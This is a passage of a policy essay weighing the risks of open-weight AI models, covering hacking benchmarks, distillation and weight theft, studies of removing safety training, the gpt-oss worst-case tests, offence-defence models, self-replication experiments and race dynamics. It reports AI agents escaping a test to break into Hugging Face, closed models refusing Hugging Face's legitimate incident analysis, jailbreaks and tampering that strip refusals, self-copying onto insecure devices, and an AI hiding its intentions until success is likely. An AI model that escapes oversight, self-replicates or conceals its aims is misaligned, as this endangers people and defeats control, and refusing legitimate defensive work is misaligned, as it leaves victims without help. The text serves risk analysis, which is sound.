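Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had an interest in showing that its own caution was justified, but its results are not the only evidence. CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity. The independent estimates disagree about whether it had caught up with Mythos Preview overall. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the frontier, which puts it level with the best models of April, when Mythos Preview appeared. Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months, which puts it level with the best models of January or February,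 before Mythos Preview existed. The Straits Times reports that in a test by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. GLM-5.3 may therefore have been close to Mythos Preview at building an exploit but further behind at using one to take over a network.

That would still be an abrupt change, since Kimi K3 achieved no full exploits on the same benchmark in July. If open models can go from none to 12% within weeks, the gradual warning Alexander describes may not come, at least in some fields.

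The delay probably helped most where the organisation that found the flaws could also fix them, as Mozilla did. It helped less with open-source software that volunteers maintain, and least with old equipment that nobody updates. Nobody can say how many attacks it prevented. Maintainers might have fixed more flaws with a longer head start, but the slow part was human work, so more staff might have helped them as much as more time.

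### How closed capabilities leak

Z.ai may have built GLM-5.3's hacking ability independently or partly by imitating Anthropic. The difference matters because access control slows some ways of developing a capability much more than others.

A developer can distill a closed model without stealing its weights, by questioning it and training its own model on the answers. In the *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025), DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its much larger R1 model. The Qwen model then scored 72.6% on a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it by reinforcement learning, without R1's answers. However, DeepSeek was copying its own model and could see all of its reasoning, which closed developers usually hide from customers.

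How much Chinese developers have copied from American ones is disputed. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later replied, in material published with the *Nature* version of its paper, that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, though its training data included web pages that contained some. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 150,000 of these to DeepSeek and over 13 million to MiniMax. Outsiders cannot check the account records behind such claims. Even if the counts are right, they don't measure how much the exchanges improved the resulting models.

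The February accusation did not name Z.ai. Mythos Preview would also have been hard to distil, because only approved partners could use it. Restricting access to a model thus protects it from both imitation and misuse better than a general release with safeguards does.

Theft of the weights would give the thief the whole model at once. The best-known leaks happened after developers had given copies to other people. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model. Developers who keep the weights on their own servers avoid this danger, but spies and hackers could still steal them. In the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues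 (2024) identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and steal model weights.

The size of the weights gives some protection against theft. At 100 megabits per second, copying five terabytes out of a data centre would take more than four and a half days, so a developer that limits and monitors outgoing traffic has a chance to notice. But if a foreign intelligence service stole a model and used it secretly, its lag would be close to zero while every published measurement still showed several months, and defenders would not know they had lost their head start.

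Secrecy does little to stop independent development. Once Anthropic had announced that a model could build complete exploits, every competitor knew that this was achievable. Anthropic could hardly have organised a defence without telling anyone, so some of this leakage was unavoidable. According to Axios, Z.ai then trained its model for the purpose by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, calls the ability "emergent" and reports that it developed faster than the company expected. Both accounts can be true if Z.ai set out to improve the model's hacking ability and it improved much more than planned.

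Cheaper training then lets smaller companies follow. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, by CAISI's account, but it could raise far more than that because its market value had risen to about $65 billion by July 2026. It also avoided the cost of a new base model by building GLM-5.3 on the same one as GLM-5.2. Every improvement came from further training, which more than doubled its scores on exploitation benchmarks within about two months. Z.ai could hold back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, but it had published GLM-5.2's weights in June, and a rival with enough processors and skill could have tried further training on those.

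## Whether alignment survives the release of a model's weights

If nobody could remove a model's alignment, publishing its weights would add many aligned systems and no unaligned ones. The number of capable actors, *n*, would still rise from five to thousands, but the adoption rate, *a*, would stay close to 100% among those who used the published model, so the argument for concentration would be much weaker.

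Alignment that is difficult but not impossible to remove would still help a lot. In the earlier example of a thousand actors, with *h* at 0.5 and 1% of them skipping alignment, the chance of avoiding catastrophe was 0.7%. Suppose that this 1% can get an unaligned system only by removing the alignment from a published model, and that each has a 1% chance of succeeding. The chance of avoiding catastrophe rises to 95%. If everyone who succeeds shares the altered model with the others, the chance is about 90%. Sharing does more damage when skill is uneven, because one expert can then give the altered model to people who could never have made it themselves.

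### Protections inside a model and around it

A company that hosts a closed model can protect it with what CAISI calls model-level and system-level safeguards. Model-level safeguards, such as a trained tendency to refuse to help with weapons, are part of the weights. System-level safeguards are outside the model and include filters on requests and answers, monitoring for abuse, identity checks and account bans.

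The developer of an open-weight model can publish a separate filter with the weights, but users can leave it switched off, as Casper, O’Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The developer also cannot withdraw a faulty version from people who have downloaded it. OpenAI was able to withdraw an update to its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, after outsiders found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

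A downloaded model keeps the refusals it learned in training, any gaps in its dangerous knowledge, and whatever goals its training produced until somebody changes its weights. People have removed the safeguards from current open-weight models cheaply and soon after release. GLM-5.3's safeguards were so weak that Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts without removing them.

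A model's refusals can also be incomplete when it is released. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten longer tasks that asked it to build exploits without stating a malicious purpose.

### Training a model to keep its refusals

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned most of what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and others, who found that fine-tuning typically puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely changes them. That would explain why refusals are fragile, since the knowledge is still there and a little more training can expose it again.

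Tamper-resistant training is meant to make the refusals last. The developer simulates harmful retraining, checks how the model behaves afterwards, and adjusts the original weights so that the model would still refuse. Designers often report that these defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful retraining, where a step is one small adjustment to the weights. But the best result other researchers have confirmed is only several hundred steps, according to *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026).

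The gap arises partly because designers choose their own tests. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran the same nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. For each pairing of model and tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 meant a fully compliant, specific and convincing answer. Every model's harmfulness rating exceeded 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering.

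A defence called TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also made the model perform much worse on the general-knowledge test. Before any tampering, the model scored 0.18 on that test with TAR and about 0.45 without it. Some of that drop came from not following the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood full-strength tampering. Some did better against a much weaker version. One defence, after careful tuning, cut the harmfulness score of an Alibaba model from 0.56 to 0.07. Existing defences may therefore be useful against weak tampering or accidental changes. Even harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals in these tests, so a business that adapts a model to its own paperwork can lose some of the safeguards without intending to.

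Most of the models in *TamperBench* had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but the two larger ones, with 32 billion and 70 billion, were no harder to tamper with.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a newer defence called PATCHER. Its designers thought earlier methods had simulated retraining that was too short and therefore too mild. Repeating a longer simulation for every adjustment to the model would take a lot of compute, so PATCHER runs one long simulation, records how it changed the weights, and reuses that record for many adjustments. During each adjustment, it trains the model to stay safe even with the recorded change added to its weights.

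In its designers' tests, retrained models answered 53% to 68% fewer harmful requests with PATCHER than with the next-best method. Those figures come from the most favourable of the three datasets used for the harmful retraining. On one set of test requests, models retrained on that dataset answered 56% after ordinary safety training and 18% with PATCHER. When the models were retrained on a different dataset, the share fell only from 76% to 71%.

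The method's designers ran the main experiments, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They also tested TAR and found that it did much worse than ordinary safety training, whereas Hossain and colleagues had found that it helped slightly. Because two teams disagreed about whether the same defence helps at all, a good result from a method's own designers is weak evidence that it will last.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

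O'Brien and his co-authors tried to keep a model from ever learning dangerous biology by filtering its training data. A language model generated a list of suspicious terms, and the filter set aside any document containing at least two of them. The strict version discarded all of these, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used a second model to check the documents set aside from the final phase and kept those that looked harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

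The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and tested them with harmless questions on topics related to biological weapons. In the harder question format, where a model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

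To test whether the effect of filtering would last, the researchers retrained the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The models still showed substantial resistance to learning this material after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (word fragments), more than ten times as much retraining as defences added after training had withstood. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of those defences but did not restore any of the filtered knowledge.

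This is the best evidence so far that a protection can survive release, though its scope is narrow. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped with this, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both supplied the information and retrained the model. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person with such a search tool could use it without the model. That is reassuring about simple facts, but less so if the hard part is understanding a difficult paper and putting it to use.

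The researchers also tried teaching the model false information about biological threats. This did not improve on filtering alone, and it often increased the filtered models' scores on the biology questions.

Resistance to 10,000 steps of retraining may also offer less protection than it seems to. The retraining took about 17 hours on two processors, which many individuals could afford. Casper and colleagues doubt that resistance to thousands of steps is much of a barrier when such retraining can cost only tens of dollars. They think obtaining suitable data might be a larger obstacle, but nobody knows how large. The models were also small. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters, and a larger model might learn more from any dangerous text that a filter misses.

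Filtering also discarded many harmless documents, and a model that knows little about viruses is less useful to someone developing a vaccine. A closed developer could solve this by giving trusted users a separate database of the missing material, but a developer that publishes its weights cannot tell which users to trust.

The method probably works only for some dangers. Casper, O'Brien and their co-authors conclude that it can prevent a model from learning a whole scientific field, but does not produce lasting refusals or remove knowledge of narrow topics. They leave open whether it could work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. For example, a model had to know how software fails to find the flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox.

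### OpenAI's tests before releasing gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it assumed that somebody would remove their refusals and tested how dangerous the result would be. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained private copies of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The researchers imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch.

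The copies refused almost nothing and kept their general abilities. They improved considerably in biology, partly because they no longer refused and partly because they got better at searching the web. Even so, they beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on only one of the company's own biology tests, by a single point. They barely improved at hacking and failed every exercise on a simulated network unless the researchers gave them hints, though o3 failed those exercises too.

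OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained copies did not reach that level either, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI also judged the marginal risk to be small, because on most of the biology tests some other open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss.

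These tests were more realistic than the usual check of whether a model refuses as released. Wallace and colleagues admit that they may have missed ways to make the model more dangerous, such as restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered from its training data. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology data in training, but this seems to have made little difference, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a comparable OpenAI model trained without that reduction. *Deep Ignorance* had removed nearly all the relevant text it could find, so both results can be right.

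In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel object that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a shifting baseline and made the release decision without outside oversight. SecureBio, an outside organisation, helped with some of the biology tests, but OpenAI set the threshold and decided whether to publish. The shifting baseline is a bigger problem, because small marginal risks can add up over successive releases, as Wallace and colleagues themselves warn.

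Few developers have followed OpenAI in publishing tests of harmful retraining. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without publishing comparable tests. Casper and his co-authors looked at the ten most downloaded families of open language models from 2025 and found that only gpt-oss's developer had reported such tests.

The case for releasing gpt-oss rested on its limited abilities, because retraining had removed its refusals. That argument gets weaker as open models improve. In the same tests, retrained copies of a model like GLM-5.3 would be too good at hacking for its developer to make the same case.

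### The system's own goals

A model that no longer refuses requests may still do exactly what its user asks. People would lose control in a different way if a system pursued aims nobody chose for it and resisted correction. *Deep Ignorance*, *TamperBench* and the PATCHER experiments measure models' knowledge and which requests they answer. They do not test whether retraining changes the goals a system pursues over a long task, or whether it would still let people switch it off. OpenAI's worst-case tests left out self-improvement, arguably the risk category closest to loss of control, because gpt-oss was not close to the High level in that category.

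The evidence therefore bears mainly on misuse, and at most indirectly on loss of control. Goals could well be as fragile as refusals, since both depend on the same weights, and fine-tuning on harmless data that erodes refusals might erode goals too. The success of data filtering offers little reassurance about goals, because an aligned model needs to have the right goals and filtering only keeps knowledge out. Filtering also does not produce lasting refusals, and a goal seems more like a tendency to refuse than like a fact about viruses.

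But most people who remove refusals still want a model that obeys them. If they could remove only the refusals, the breakthrough chance, *h*, might be low for most of their systems. It is unclear whether retraining can be that selective. If a model's willingness to accept correction and its refusal to commit fraud come from the same training, removing the refusal might also weaken the willingness to accept correction.

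### What a durable method would have to show

Casper and his co-authors say that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make removing them very expensive. A natural standard is that removal should cost as much as building an equivalent unaligned model from scratch. Publishing an aligned model would then give nobody an unaligned system they could not have built anyway. Running ten thousand training steps on two processors costs far less than building a frontier model.

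Removing the safeguard would also have to stay expensive for as long as the weights circulate. Suppose removal costs $10 million at release and the cost halves every nine months, as in the earlier example about training. After five years it would cost about $100,000, and a small criminal group could afford to remove a safeguard that only a state could break at release.

To show that a method is durable, people other than its designers would have to test it against kinds of tampering that the designers had not prepared for. The tests would need to use models near the frontier, give the modified models search tools, and include a tester with a budget like the one OpenAI assumed. The method would also have to leave the model about as useful as before, or most users would choose a competitor's. To assess the risk of losing control, testers would have to watch a retrained system during long tasks,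 including when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching and when someone tries to correct it, because a list of harmful questions cannot measure how it behaves in those situations.

Durable alignment training would be harmful if the developer had made a mistake. If open models had refusals as cautious as those of closed models, and nobody could remove them, Hugging Face might have found no model that would analyse the code used against it. A flaw in a model's goals would be worse, because the people best placed to notice it could not repair their own copies. A good method would therefore have to block a few dangerous changes and permit nearly all others. A model trained with PATCHER could reportedly still learn harmless new tasks, which meets part of this requirement.

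A durable method would protect only the models whose developers used it. Casper et al. examined the documentation for ten model families and found no mention of tamper-resistant training. If nine developers adopted a method that worked perfectly and a tenth published an equally capable model without it, anyone who wanted an unaligned system would download the tenth developer's model.

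## Whether aligned systems can contain unaligned ones

In the earlier numerical example, with five capable actors in the closed world and a thousand in the open one, successful alignment protects more under concentration only if the breakthrough chance, *h*, is above roughly 0.095. Nobody has measured *h*, because no unaligned system has yet been able to cause a catastrophe. It depends partly on who is defending. If the leading developers succeed at alignment, the defenders will have aligned AI and far more computing power than almost anyone who downloads a model.

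### One bad apple or one good one

People who disagree about how many projects should develop advanced AI have argued over whether one irresponsible project would put everyone at risk or one responsible project would keep everyone safe. In one such exchange, the optimist listed what a single responsible developer could do. It could find an alignment method and share it. It could show by experiment that ordinary training produces power-seeking AI, which would make every other project more careful. Or it could work out safety practices that still let a company compete, leaving rivals no excuse not to adopt them.

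The sceptic replied that sharing an alignment method means giving competitors valuable secrets, and that alarming evidence might gain only one to three years before open-source developers and others caught up. The sceptic thought that these three things, if they happened, would have about a 75%, 30% and 20% chance respectively of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe.

The optimist would rather have five projects, two of which have solved alignment, than one project with a 40% chance of having solved it. If the lone project's system would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe when unaligned, the overall chance of avoiding one is 70%. By the formula, the five-project world, which contains three unaligned systems, matches that 70% only if each has a breakthrough chance *h* of about 11% or less. The two aligned projects therefore have to reduce *h* from 50% to 11%. If there were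 a thousand unaligned systems instead of three, they would have to reduce it to about 0.04%.

The optimist conceded that the good apple might stop winning once AI could design weapons that end the world, and later became more worried about racing, preferring two projects to either one or six. Most of the proposed rescues also rely on persuasion, which could change the mind of a developer who skipped alignment out of haste or ignorance but would not stop someone who removed it on purpose. The aligned systems would have to defend people directly against that person.

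### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) examined a general reason to expect the aligned side to win. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources have an equally good one. Suppose that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and 99 groups of people, each as well equipped as the AI, control the rest. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI can, each should end up with about as much influence as the AI, and people should keep about 99% of it.

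The assumption doesn't require people to copy the AI's moves after seeing them. If a hostile system plans a surprise attack, the matching strategy might be to find and destroy that system first. But this requires people to know the system exists.

Open weights need not upset the balance of resources, because few people who download a model have many processors to run it on. Problems with open weights are more likely to come from exceptions to the assumption, several of which Christiano himself described.

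The most important exception is that alignment might be too hard, in which case people would have no AI they could rely on to carry out the matching strategy. Successful alignment removes this problem for the leading developers. Other exceptions remain:

- **People are fragile.** An aligned system has to keep its people alive. An AI that cares about nothing biological can threaten them with a plague, and they cannot make the same threat in return.
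- **People can change their minds.** If an AI does whatever a person wants, an enemy can redirect it by persuading or deceiving that person.
- **People want other things.** They care about their health and happiness as well as about influence, so they will spend resources on a pleasant life that a rival would spend on winning.
- **People may coordinate badly.** AIs with simple, explicit goals might find it easier to strike a deal and stick to it than people do.

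Another objection is that an obedient AI will act on its user's mistakes. If a minister forbids a defensive measure because he does not understand it, a system that accepts correction will comply, whereas an unaligned system can act without a user's approval.

Even if the assumption holds, it doesn't guarantee safety. It concerns shares of influence over the long run, and a world that kept 99% of its influence could still lose hundreds of millions of people to an epidemic. The assumption is therefore more reassuring about an AI that wants to take over, which must outcompete everyone, than about a person who wants mass death, who need not. A critic of the assumption thought that a group intent on destroying humanity could probably do so today with 0.25% of the world's resources. Nobody has tested that figure, but if it is even roughly right, resources are a poor guide to *h*.

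### What careful defenders will not do

Byrnes doubts that aligned systems could usually stop an unaligned one, and expects responsible actors to be reluctant to use their AGIs aggressively. For example, an unaligned system can break into a data centre and take the processors it needs, but a company that did the same to stop it would be committing a crime.

Different defenders would face different legal limits. A security company can protect its clients' networks but has few rights on anyone else's. The police can act on other people's property, but usually only in their own country and after somebody has broken the law. An army can act abroad, but it risks starting a war. If an unaligned system at first gained influence legally, for example by making money and persuading people, all of these defenders might lack grounds to stop it until it was strong.

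Obeying the law brings advantages as well. Lawful defenders can ask banks to freeze accounts, ask cloud companies to switch off machines, and warn the public through channels people trust. An outlaw system has to steal what it uses or hide to get it. These advantages would matter least against an attack that was over in days, because the defence needs time to work.

Governments could give defensive AI wider powers in advance, such as permission to disable an infected machine without its owner's consent. That would lower *h* but raise controller misuse, *m*, because whoever holds such powers can use them against people who have done nothing wrong. The defence that Byrnes thinks might succeed, a friendly AGI that people cannot switch off, is an extreme version of this trade-off.

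### Does better AI favour attackers or defenders?

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, describes the usual argument about AI, in which one person fears that it will let anyone make a bioweapon and another replies that he will ask his own AI for a vaccine. Tabarrok doubts that new technology usually changes the balance much, partly because death rates in conflicts show no clear long-run trend despite centuries of new weapons.

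A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, agrees that the lack of a trend in conflict deaths is interesting but argues that these deaths do not measure the balance between offense and defense. Nuclear missiles, for example, are far easier to launch than to stop, yet nobody has died in a nuclear attack since 1945, because the few governments that have them expect retaliation. The threat of retaliation would deter thousands of anonymous people with downloaded models less effectively.

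Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both improve by the same amount. Their answer for software is that attackers gain first and defenders gain later. They consider a program with *N* flaws. Attackers find *A* of them and defenders find *D*, each at random and independently of the other. A flaw is useful to an attacker only if the defenders have not found it, so the expected number of useful flaws is

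S = A × (N − D) / N

If a program has 100 flaws and attackers and defenders each find 10, the defenders will have found only about one of the attackers' ten, so the attackers can still use about nine. If each side finds 50, the attackers can use about 25. That number falls back to about nine when each side finds 90, and to zero when each finds all 100. It rises at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws, then falls as the defenders find nearly all of them.

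This model is too favorable to defenders because it treats a flaw as harmless as soon as they find it. Most of the serious flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source maintainers during Project Glasswing had no patch six weeks into the project. If defenders fix only a fraction *p* of the flaws they find before attackers strike, the number of flaws attackers can use is A × (1 − pD/N).

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Useful to attackers if defenders repair all they find | If they repair half | If they repair 14% |
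|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 46.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 86 |

If defenders repair half or less of what they find, better tools never start to favour them, and attackers keep gaining until nothing is left to find. The 14% in the last column is the early Glasswing figure. The true share would be higher after a few months, so the figure shows the danger of moving too fast more than it predicts an outcome. In this model, delaying attackers' access by a few months helps mainly by raising *p*.

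Wide access to one model could also help defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools may be more likely than people to find the same flaws as each other, which favours the defence. If a bank and a thief run the same open-weight model on the same software, the bank has a good chance of finding whatever the thief finds. The bank still has to find the flaw first and repair it in time. Defenders also have to find flaws faster than programmers introduce them in new code.

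Garfinkel and Dafoe give missile defence as an exception to this pattern, because each interceptor has some chance of missing. If a ship fires two interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, 4% of missiles get through. That is an average of 0.4 missiles out of ten, but 40 out of a thousand, even though the defender has added interceptors in proportion to the missiles. Beyond some point, additional interceptors would also get in one another's way, which limits how many the ship can use.

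The formula for *n* capable actors assumes that each unaligned system, like each of those missiles, has a fixed chance of getting through. If defences against AI work like missile defence, even a small *h* becomes dangerous as *n* grows. If they work like the software model with quick repairs, *h* should fall towards zero as both sides improve, and the number of actors would matter much less.

### Cyberattacks and the Hugging Face case

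Defence has the best prospects in software, because a repair removes a flaw for everyone who installs it. In one rare case, AI helped defend Hugging Face against an attack by OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test and that nobody was directing at the company.

The agents got in through a malicious dataset that exploited the way Hugging Face processes uploads. They then collected passwords and access keys and moved between several internal systems over a weekend. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they entered the company's production systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to the company's own monitoring, which uses language models to pick out the important security alerts.

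Hugging Face then had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse. Anthropic's closed models, Opus and Fable, refused much of this work (Fortune, 2026) because it meant submitting real attack commands, and their safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an intruder. So the company ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It took hours instead of the usual days to work out the order of events, which keys the intruder had touched and which of the intruder's actions were decoys. None of the stolen keys or attack data had to leave the company.

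This is good evidence that an open model can help a defender against a stronger model. GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier, while OpenAI's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an even more capable unreleased model. Reading the record of an attack is easier than carrying one out, so defenders may need a capable model but not the best one. This suggests that they could keep much of this benefit if developers published only models that trail the frontier.

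The case is weaker evidence that open models stop attacks. By Hugging Face's account, GLM-5.2 did the analysis, but the agents had already reached internal datasets and several keys before anybody noticed them. People had to close the entry points, rebuild machines and replace the keys. Hugging Face also has expert staff and its own processors, which most hospitals lack.

A closed developer could meet the same need by approving defenders before an emergency and relaxing its safeguards for them, but the defenders would still have to send it their sensitive data. Hugging Face itself says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

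Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* quotes Philip Rathle, an executive at the software company Neo4j, who cites the case as evidence that open models matter for defence. It also quotes Anthropic's head of international business, Guillaume Princen, who thinks open weights carry "more risk by definition". Both could be right, since victims can use a released model to investigate an attack and thieves can use the same model to carry one out.

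### Biology

It is less clear that AI already helps attackers in biology. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on producing a virus. Some had mid-2025 language models and the internet, and the others had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without. Those percentages represent about four and five people, so the trial was unlikely to detect an effect on full completion unless it was very large.

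The results for single tasks were a little more worrying. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical one, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI held them back slightly, to 2.6 times.

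The trial is reassuring about novices using the models of 2025. By late 2026, those models were more than a year old. The trial did not test trained biologists, who might benefit more from the advice because they already have the lab skills to carry it out. It also did not measure how much AI helps defenders.

The main reason for pessimism is that defences can take a long time to test, make and deploy, even when they are designed quickly. In January 2020 Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Trials and manufacturing took most of that time. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only the first few days, and people would still have had to make and inject the doses.

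Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their reasoning suggests that defenders win once they have covered every route an attacker might take. Each vaccine covers one pathogen, and there are too many possible pathogens to prepare for each. Filters that clean indoor air would work against nearly any airborne pathogen, including new ones, but owners would have to install them in millions of buildings before an attack.

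The field with the weakest defences matters most, because an attacker can choose where to strike. If *h* were one in a thousand for cyberattacks and one in five for engineered diseases, a person who wanted mass death and could attempt either would have about a one in five chance of getting through, despite the excellent cyber defences. A thief with no interest in disease would still have only a one in a thousand chance, so *h* depends on what the person or system wants as well as on what it can do.

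### Systems that copy themselves

If an unaligned system could spread by itself, the number of actors would not stay fixed. One careless user could start a system that grew into thousands of running copies, and no one, including that user, could switch them all off. AISI says the consequences could range from a nuisance, like a spam bot, to costly cyberattacks, and may be especially hard to reverse.

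RepliBench, by Black, Stickland and colleagues at AISI, uses 86 tasks to test for the abilities such a system would need: obtaining money and other resources, getting a model's weights out of its developer's control, starting copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running for a long time. The five frontier models tested succeeded at many of the components and were improving rapidly, but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating.

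The developer of an open-weight model has already done the second of these jobs by publishing the weights. To spread, a closed system would have to get past its developer's security and steal its own weights, while the weights of GLM-5.2 can simply be downloaded. Self-replication is therefore a greater concern with open weights than with closed ones at any given level of ability.

In its own experiments, published on 12 October 2026, Anthropic found that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out many of the steps of copying themselves onto poorly secured household devices, but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, though in simplified tests from which Anthropic had removed some security steps. Anthropic expected the small models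 to complete the sequence by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

Outside experts disagreed about how much this matters. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the post and no immediate crisis, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, worried that a worm able to improvise might break into devices its designer had never considered. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the possibility worth considering but said nobody yet knows how likely it is.

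The experiments show that the remaining obstacles are practical and that better models could overcome them, but they do not show that a spreading system would be powerful. Anthropic expects such systems to spread slowly and run on cheap, insecure hardware. Defenders would have better machines and probably better models, and they could secure the devices that the system depends on. But millions of those devices belong to people who never update them, so this defence also depends on owners acting. The greater danger is that a slow, weak system stays in place and later reaches more powerful processors, which Anthropic also considers possible.

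### Would a small disaster come first?

If defences are not ready, people might still improve them after an early failure. Scott Alexander's case for waiting depends on a small disaster prompting a ban before a large one happens. In his Astral Codex Ten essay, he cites 9/11, Covid and the Hugging Face attack as examples of how strongly people react. He also thinks the offence-defence balance would favour the aligned side even after open models caught up, but gives no argument for this.

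Human misuse of AI would probably cause a small disaster before a catastrophe, because criminals are numerous, impatient and often incompetent. If each early attempt has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the first has a 99% chance of serving as a warning instead.

People still have to notice the warning and understand what caused it. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not know which model was behind it, or even whether the model was open or closed. Anthropic took until August 2026 to discover an incident from the previous January involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the incident, and the company then widened the search to about 481 million. The developer of an open model has no such records, because people run the model on their own machines, so investigators would depend on what the attacker left behind.

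People can also learn different lessons from the same event. The attack on Hugging Face came from a closed developer's systems, and an open model helped Hugging Face recover. The attack was a strong warning about AI in general, but it also gave supporters of open weights one of their best examples. A ban on open weights would become likely only after a disaster that people could clearly trace to an open model.

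People would be much less likely to get a warning if an AI hid its intentions. Alexander makes an exception for this case, partly because preparing for it might take years of alignment research. If such an AI waits until it correctly judges that it has a 90% chance of success, its first attempt has only a 10% chance of failing and alerting people. Weaker systems might act sooner, at lower odds, but their failures would help only if people treated them as evidence about stronger systems rather than isolated faults.

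People could also get a warning without a disaster if laboratory tests revealed a system's hidden aims. A developer with a working alignment method would be most useful here, since it would probably also know a good deal about what misalignment looks like. Because the weights would be public, that developer, universities and governments could all test each open-weight model on the day of its release, but they couldn't test a copy that someone had retrained in private.

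## Whether a few developers would align their systems and cooperate

Successful alignment requires the leading developers to use a working method as well as have one, and having few developers doesn't guarantee that they will. In the earlier example of five developers with *h* at 0.5, alignment raised the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 94 percentage points if each developer had a 99% chance of adopting the method. If that chance is 80%, alignment adds 56 points, and if it is 50%, only 21. Even 21 points is far more than the fraction of a point that alignment adds among a thousand actors, but most of the protection depends on five competing developers being careful.

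### A race with one winner

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race among *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

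A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

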